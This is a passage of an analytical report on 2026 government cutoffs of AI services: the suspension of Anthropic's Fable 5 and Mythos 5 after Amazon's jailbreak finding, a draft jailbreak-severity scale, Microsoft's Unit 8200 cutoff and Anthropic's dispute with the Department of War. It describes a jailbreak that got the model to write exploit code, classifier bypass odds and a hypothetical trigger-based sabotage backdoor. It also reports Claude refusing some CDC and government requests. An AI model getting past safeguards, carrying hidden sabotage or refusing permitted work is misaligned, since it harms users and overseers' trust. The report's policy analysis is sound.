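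The government said it tried persuasion first. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials described the order as a last resort after hours of calls. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

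Anthropic's side denies that it had a fair chance. A source close to the company said it had told the government several times about the 9 June release and nobody had objected. The source familiar with Anthropic who spoke to Herrera and Nolan said officials had given no sign before the ultimatum that they saw Fable 5 as a security threat. The two accounts differ on what happened on Friday morning, and outsiders can't settle that without a record of the calls.

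Amazon's researchers used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit reproduced the demonstration, including its small model Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the prompting technique gave access only to routine defensive work.

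Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test, and the government hasn't published evidence against it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

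The tests cover only what Amazon obtained. They show that weaker models could find those particular flaws, but not how far the technique would have gone with more effort on harder targets, which is what a security official would worry about. Anthropic's own rules also make the incident look less trivial than the company suggests. Its published list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop includes developing exploits, so the code demonstration was arguably a failure of the safeguards even though it gave an attacker nothing new.

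According to Nolan, unnamed sources told the news site Semafor that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. This would matter a great deal if true, but Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access in their talks with the company.

The government also had to explain why it acted against only one company. An official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos. This is a reason to worry about the underlying model, but it doesn't rebut Anthropic's finding that other models could do everything described in Amazon's report. Some observers suspected a link to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any link.

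### What a narrower order could have done

Commerce could have reduced the risk in several ways without a worldwide shutdown.

| Option | Who keeps access | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Make Anthropic block the type of request in Amazon's report | Everyone | A hurried filter also blocks a lot of ordinary programming |
| Exclude only users in the countries the cited rule covers | Nearly everyone | Determined users disguise their location |
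| Allow a list of approved organisations | Vetted companies and agencies | The public loses Fable 5, and officials choose who gets the model |
| Control only the weights | All customers | Does nothing about the jailbreak, and bars foreign researchers at Anthropic |
| Give several days' notice | Everyone, for now | Leaves the flaw open if attackers already know it |

The best choice on 12 June was probably a temporary, deliberately crude filter on Fable 5. Anthropic's classifiers could already send blocked requests to an older model. Widening them to block nearly all requests to look for software flaws would have annoyed programmers for a couple of weeks but left the model available for everything else. According to Sacks, the government asked for a fix, so Anthropic may share the blame for not offering one. But ninety minutes is too short to design and test even a crude filter.

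An exception for approved organisations was also possible from the start. Several weeks earlier, officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told them that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China, and Anthropic cut it off when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, report that the episode damaged trust and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

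The jailbreak alone was a poor reason to withdraw Mythos 5, because a way past Fable 5's safeguards is of little use to someone who already has the version with fewer safeguards. Doubts about who had access to Mythos 5 were a better reason, and may explain why the order included it. But the government could have kept access for the organisations on its own approved list and suspended only those added later. Instead, organisations using Mythos 5 to repair their systems lost it for two weeks.

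*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) presents the case for the sweeping order. If officials believe that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the conservative move is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. This is a good reason to shut down access for a day or two while experts examine the evidence, but it gets weaker with each further day. By the following Tuesday, the two sides were at an impasse and the controls were still in force.

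### The terms of return

Access came back in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign staff (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed under control. The list solved the problem of nationality, because a provider can check which organisation holds an account much more easily than a person's passport. However, Commerce kept its claim that letting a foreigner use a model is a deemed export. Tech Policy Press noted that the letter explicitly addressed deemed exports by exempting those on the list.

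On 30 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that he cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the models, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. Commerce can bring the requirement back if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

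The technical part of the settlement was a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Someone who keeps trying could still get through. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and 100 blocked requests from one account should attract attention. Anthropic also says that what gets through is sometimes too vague to help an attacker.

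Anthropic's promises to the government go well beyond this one flaw:

- Government testers get early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release. Anthropic's own technical staff will work with them.
- Anthropic will notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will show them its threat reports before publication.
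- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and competitors on a voluntary testing standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continues nearly two years of earlier cooperation. Early testing could well have prevented the June crisis if officials had tried the safeguards and raised objections before the launch. But Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government, had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon still found a problem within days. Early access therefore reduces surprises but can't rule them out.

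Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, published by AI Frontiers, praises it because researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may report the same flaw to other companies. But Anthropic doesn't pay for reports, and the programme covers only hacking, not areas such as biological and chemical weapons. Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

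### A scale for jailbreak severity

In June the two sides had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted one with partners including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which raised the alarm. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic bases the level on the sum of four scores. The draft is detailed enough to apply to the June jailbreak.

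| Score | What it measures | The June jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero on Anthropic's tests, because weaker models did the same |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on | Above zero, because it found several flaws, but probably low |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack | Uncertain; the prompting seems to have been simple |
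| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get the technique | High if, as Moussouris says, the researchers asked ordinary defenders' questions |

The June jailbreak scores CJS-0 whatever its other scores, because scoring stops when the capability gain is zero. This is sensible, since even a technique that anyone can find and use isn't dangerous if it provides only what people can already get elsewhere. The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell would have been serious then but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

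The result depends heavily on that one score. If government testers had given the jailbreak even the lowest positive score for capability gain, the other three scores would have counted toward the total, and two of them might have been high. Evaluators also have to agree on what counts as an existing tool. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop it from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, so every new model from a competitor changes the basis for comparison.

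Evaluators may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They could raise it if, for example, a jailbreak exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer could not quickly block the jailbreak. Neither seems to apply here, since Anthropic described the flaws as minor and already known, and it had a new classifier within about two weeks.

The draft doesn't settle whose score counts when a company and a government disagree, and it doesn't tie any level to a government response. Both gaps would have mattered in June. Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures at once for the most severe class, but even if officials themselves rated a case CJS-0, the rating would restrain them only if they had agreed in advance not to withdraw a model at that level. A company that drafts a scale after losing a dispute also has an interest in a scale that would have supported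 its side. Amazon's involvement makes this less of a worry, but people who don't sell AI models need to test the scale.

### Reactions abroad and at home

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrialised democracies, met in Évian, France, five days after the shutdown. President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but described their response as "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access on and off, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington because the technology "should be available for all countries" (The National, 2026).

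The G7 Research Group records that the leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the strongest models and agreed to share data and develop common standards for assessing AI. The controls were not lifted until almost two weeks later, after Anthropic's own negotiations with Commerce.

Other European politicians drew broader conclusions. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug the infrastructure they control. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 before it went offline. Few of them can have come to depend on a three-day-old model, and Anthropic's other models kept running, so the politicians' alarm makes more sense as a fear of future cutoffs. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), France's AI and digital council complained instead that Washington's idea of digital sovereignty closely resembled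 China's, in which the state asserts control.

More than 80 security specialists, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter urging Lutnick to lift the restrictions. By Baran's count, more than 100 researchers eventually complained that the ban was obstructing legitimate defence work. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that AI companies would become less open with the government if disclosures could lead to a ban. His concern is plausible, although in this case Amazon made the disclosure and lost little by it.

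On 18 June four House members from both parties, Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, responded to the lack of explanation by sending Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. They also asked whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem before the order, and what it would have to do to get the order lifted. They wanted answers by 26 June, the day Commerce let Mythos 5 return to selected users. If Lutnick had published answers to those four questions, outsiders could have judged most of the dispute themselves.

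### US policy since June

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system. Agencies were to create a classified test to identify models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers of such models could then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing them to trusted partners, and to work with officials on selecting those partners. The order expressly bars its use to create mandatory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The deadline for designing the system was 1 August (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026).

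The June directive made the voluntary system look much less optional. After the shutdown, an official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. Later in June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request, but complained that such reviews weren't sustainable.

In July CNBC reported that the government was taking over decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves about who could use the strongest models. The report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relies on anonymous sources. One said that companies would need explicit approval for each partner in programmes like Glasswing. Another said that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of access. A White House official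 denied that the White House approves releases and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

Both accounts may be accurate. Officials don't need formal power to approve releases if a company expects to receive an export control letter for refusing a request. One person told Axios that the June order had created a "de-facto licensing regime" because companies wouldn't dare to cross the White House.

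The administration finished the framework in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' September report, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A coalition of groups from the left and right called for its release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that the companies that had read the rules were large, while the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer can't easily comply with rules it hasn't seen, or tell whether they apply to it.

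American open-weight models are reportedly exempt from the review (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The exemption protects a part of the industry that competes with cheap Chinese models, and Sacks had warned in July that the United States could lose the AI race if it let rules slow it down. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because early testing matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw after release. The government could still shut down Fable 5 if testing missed something.

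In mid-October the framework was still secret. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That last question matters to the G7 countries that asked for access in June.

Commerce's November chip rule doesn't regulate who may use an American AI model. Lutnick's letter of 30 June still applies to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and its terms allow Commerce to restore the licence requirement without going to Congress or a court.

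## Refusing a government a use of the service

Governments also buy cloud and AI services, and providers sometimes object to how governments use them. In September 2025 Microsoft switched off some services for an Israeli military intelligence unit. Five months later Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for two purposes, and the government tried to shut the company out of federal work.

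### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian*, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Israel's military signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit collected millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. Sources in the unit told the reporters that the recordings had helped officers prepare air strikes. In May, after a review, Microsoft had said it found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

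Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so it opened another review and brought in the law firm Covington & Burling. Because Microsoft promises not to read its customers' content, the reviewers worked from the company's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages, rather than the unit's files. These records supported parts of the newspaper's report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI subscriptions. Microsoft kept selling other services to the Israeli military and continued its cybersecurity work for the country.

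The cutoff ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance, but the surveillance probably continued. *The Guardian* reported that within days of its first article, published seven weeks before the cutoff, the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of recordings out of the Dutch data centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them in Amazon's cloud.

Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get because of its privacy commitments. A provider that doesn't read its customers' data will often learn of a forbidden use only from a leak, so a usage policy is a weak restraint on a secretive customer.

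### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a good working relationship. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

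Anthropic gave the military a looser usage policy than its commercial customers. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always forbidden two uses:

- **Lethal autonomous warfare.** Claude could in principle identify a military target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch a strike, all without a human decision.
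- **Mass surveillance of Americans.** Claude could sift and combine personal information about very large numbers of people.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law wasn't written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

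A Pentagon spokesman denied that the military wanted either use, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, the two sides were arguing about who sets the limits, and no planned operation depended on the answer. Both positions would also look less urgent, since the Department would have lost little by accepting the limits for the time being and Anthropic would have risked little by dropping them. However, the contract's terms could still apply after the spokesman's assurance no longer held.

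Two incidents added to the Department's distrust of Anthropic. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The news reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei, wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and nobody has shown that the company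 tried to stop it.

### The deadline and the designations

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei. By an account that the government hasn't disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier barred from government systems because it is found to endanger them. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for directing industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

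Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a tyre supplier to the military from using Claude to answer customer emails.

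Among civilian agencies, the Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal staffing, blocked access the same day, and the Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed within days. The customers themselves ended the service, in most cases with little time to arrange a replacement.

The Department of War prepared the formal documents afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March, and that same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said "I think we are very close here." By 6 March the Department's chief information officer had ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which would have run until early September.

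It is unclear how far the removal went. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Department cancelled its contracts and started removing Claude, but in the California case the government's lawyers argued that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about how the measures would affect them.

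### Whether Anthropic could interfere during an operation

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned that the Department would be running a "black box" that might contain hidden back doors.

Anthropic could do some of this to a commercial customer whose requests go to its own service. Claude Gov works differently. Anthropic hands the model to the Department or to one of its main contractors, and from then on it can't reach it. Two Anthropic executives gave sworn statements on this, and the government produced no evidence against them:

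- Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and can't see the Department's prompts.
- A deployed model doesn't change by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which then replaces the old one.
- The Department and the cloud companies test each new model before the Department approves it, and Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests.
- Claude Gov's monitoring system gives prompts a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores.

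As far as Anthropic was concerned, then, Claude Gov was a copy held by the customer. The contractor or cloud company that ran the machines could presumably still have stopped the service, but it could have done the same with any supplier's model.

Only the contract prohibited the two forbidden uses. Anthropic couldn't enforce the limits by technical means or directly see what the military was doing. If it had learned of a violation, it could have complained, sued, ended the contract or declined to supply the next model. A contractor's lawyers might also have stopped a forbidden use to protect their own company. These were real constraints, but none of them would have stopped Claude during a battle.

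The Department gradually gave up its original claim. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from model updates, and the government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern".

The claim that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military decisions is harder to dismiss. Michael based it on a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him there that the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since the alternative was a flat ban. But it could be worse than a flat ban for a commander, because a plan might depend on whether a company executive answered the phone and agreed.

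### What a supplier of later versions can change

Anthropic still controls what it builds next, as the table shows.

| | Commercial Claude on Anthropic's own service | Claude Gov already in use | A later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Anthropic stop it? | Yes, within minutes | No | It can decline to supply it |
| Can Anthropic change its behaviour? | Yes, with filters or a new model | No | Yes, through training before delivery |
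| What can the customer do? | Switch to a fallback | Keep using it | Test it, reject it or keep the old one |

Training can change a model's behaviour in ways that no contract mentions. Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles, such as weighing helpfulness against harm, and Claude itself refuses some requests. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit appeals court opinion, notes that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A new version of Claude could refuse more often, or give vaguer answers on a sensitive subject, without anyone at Anthropic intending to interfere with the military.

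Testing catches this kind of change fairly well. If the Department tries 3,000 realistic prompts on a new version and sees no failures, it can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on similar prompts is below about 0.1 per cent, since a model that failed on 1 in 1,000 prompts would pass all 3,000 only 5 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the military sends 100,000 such requests a day, up to about 100 a day could still fail, but the test would have caught a general refusal to work.

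Deliberate sabotage is much harder to detect. A supplier could in principle train a model to behave normally unless a prompt mentions a particular place or date, and testers who never tried that place or date would miss the sabotage. According to Lawfare, the government argued that undisclosed guardrails reflecting Anthropic's private morality could endanger soldiers and civilians. The concern is technically sound, but it applies to every supplier of large models, including those the Department would turn to instead. The government conceded this and said the difference with Anthropic was a lack of trust.

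The Department can also refuse any new version and keep the one it has tested. That protects it from sabotage but leaves it with a model that falls further behind every few months. An army whose opponents use current models can't do this for long, so a supplier has leverage over a customer that needs its improvements. But that leverage takes months to work, which gives the customer time to change suppliers, while an off switch works in minutes. Michael's memo treated the two as one danger, although only an off switch would justify an emergency exclusion.

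### Two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Both let the government exclude a supplier to reduce "supply chain risk", but Congress defined the term more broadly in the later one.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, first enacted in the 2011 National Defense Authorization Act | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
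|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
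| Which court | Federal district court in California | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Under either law, the Secretary must find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

The section 3252 designation was narrower than Hegseth's public announcement. Justice Department lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War. Contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

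### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the President and Hegseth had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Her evidence was mostly the officials' own statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written that the risk rose when Anthropic became more hostile "through the press". Nobody in the government had recorded any supply chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public.

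Lin also ruled that the government should have heard from Anthropic before acting, because the company could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to deployed models. She found that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacking, so a supplier that openly insists on contract terms isn't an adversary under it. The Department had also broken its own procedures. Hegseth didn't explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

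The government didn't defend Hegseth's ban on contractors doing other business with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute allowed it. The government defeated a separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some claims about agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none. Lin left the Department free to choose another AI supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

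### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the Department from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the section 4713 designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement while the United States was at war with Iran. At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that even setting aside the fear of a kill switch, the Department would still be dealing with an unpredictable model (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

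In September Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They read "manipulate" in a neutral sense, as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow. They concluded that Anthropic fits the definition, however good its motives, because it controls how Claude behaves and declines to allow some uses. The test, they wrote, is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case).

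The majority didn't find that Anthropic had a back door. It answered the company's denial by saying that the Department would need new versions, since it can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". According to Bot Mutiny, the majority also accepted Hegseth's view that a clean break was better than examining every contractor's use of Claude. It held that any failure to give early notice was harmless, because the Department sent Anthropic its evidence on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider.

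The two courts reached opposite conclusions on free speech. The D.C. Circuit held that the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for advocating AI regulation. The courts differed partly because the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Department's supply chain, while Lin also reviewed the broader measures. The refused term can explain why the Department stopped buying Claude and told its contractors not to use it on military work, but not why the federal housing finance regulator had to stop too, or why a contractor should give up unrelated business with Anthropic.

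Even for the narrower exclusion, the majority's account of the motive has a weakness. In the California case, the Department said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. Anthropic's signing on 27 February wouldn't have removed that fear, yet Hegseth had offered to drop the matter if it signed. Either the contract term was the real issue and the talk of sabotage was a pretext, or the Department was prepared to sign with a company it suspected of sabotage.

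### The dissent and the appeal

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She interpreted "manipulate" in light of the law's history and the neighbouring terms in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On that reading, she argued, the word covers subversive acts carried out by deception, but not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

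Her reading seems better. On the majority's definitions, a software company that suspends a customer for not paying also "denies" the use of its product by controlling how it works, and Congress is unlikely to have regarded that as a supply chain threat. The Secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that nothing milder would do, but those conditions restrain him very little if a court accepts that the wish for a clean break meets them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The majority's best textual argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "adversary". That suggests Congress wanted the law to cover more people, but it doesn't imply that the law covers innocent conduct.

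The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, so the two rulings can both stand. For now the Department may exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work on them, but the government may not enforce its wider ban. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the full court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. The government's appeal against Lin's March order was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

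### Who should set the limits

The Department's best argument, which doesn't depend on sabotage, is that voters choose the president and Congress, who answer for how the country fights and spies, but nobody elected Amodei. If a company is allowed to rule out lawful operations, it sets part of the nation's defence policy, and soldiers may find out too late what their tools won't do. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, filed a brief on the government's side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he criticises Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a "mission-critical" supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Few companies supply the best models, so a limit that all of them adopted would work almost like a law.

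Anthropic could answer that it knows better than a general how its models fail. A manufacturer that won't certify a part for a certain load is giving engineering advice, and the buyer is usually wise to take it. This argument fits autonomous weapons well, because Anthropic objected that Claude makes mistakes, and it could drop the limit once a model was reliable enough. The argument fits surveillance less well. Anthropic did worry that Claude would collect too much, but it mainly objected that the law is out of date, which is a political judgement. Companies are allowed to make political judgements too, and agreeing to "all lawful uses" would in practice let the Department's own lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret.

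A supplier's refusal blocks a use only if the customer can't get the service elsewhere. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. But the six-month phase-out suggests that replacing Claude was not easy, and the government's later interest in Anthropic's newer models suggests that the alternatives weren't equivalent.

Timing matters at least as much. Anthropic stated its limits before the Department signed the new contract, left the Department's existing copies running and repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier. A customer told of a limit in advance can plan around it. A supplier that imposed a new limit during an operation, or hid one in the model, would deserve exclusion, and ordinary procurement rules would let the Department stop buying from it in any case. The proposal for real-time phone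 calls was a mistake on Anthropic's part because it would have left the Department without an answer until the moment of use.

Microsoft had more freedom to refuse than Anthropic did. The Israeli unit could move its data but had little power to punish an American company. The Department of War was both Anthropic's customer and part of the government that regulates it, and could threaten far more than the loss of one contract.

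### Exclusion and compulsion

At the February meeting Hegseth threatened both to exclude Anthropic as a danger and to compel it to supply Claude as a company essential to national security. Lin took this as evidence that the fear of sabotage wasn't genuine. No one who truly expected a supplier to sabotage its software would force that supplier to deliver more of it. A defender of Hegseth could reply that a product may be indispensable while its owner is unreliable, but that is a reason to seize control of the product or replace it.

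The government never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so nobody has tested whether the Act could make a company drop its usage policy. But the measures of 27 February involved some compulsion. While ordering agencies to stop using Claude, Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic wasn't helpful during the phase-out, and Hegseth announced that the company would keep serving the Department for up to six months. In April, less than two months after the designation, news reports cited in Lin's ruling said that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Department of War, had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

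## Judging whether a cutoff protects or coerces

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses or face a penalty, which most people would call an attempt at coercion. Few cutoffs come with such a clear demand. Anthropic demanded nothing from the hackers it banned, and the June order included no demands on the German and Korean customers who lost Fable 5. Philosophers disagree about whether coercion depends on what the victim loses, what the other side wants, or the power one side holds over the other.

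A coercive cutoff isn't necessarily wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* says that few people believe coercion is always unjustified, since no society seems able to do without some of it. Sanctions on a government at war, for example, are meant to coerce it, as most of their supporters would say.

### Worse off than what?

Most of the modern debate goes back to "Coercion", a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Slightly simplified, Nozick held that one party coerces another out of doing something when all of these are true:

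- The coercer wants to prevent the act and tells the other party what will follow from it.
- That consequence would make the act less attractive than holding back.
- The other party believes the coercer.
- The other party holds back, at least partly to avoid the consequence.

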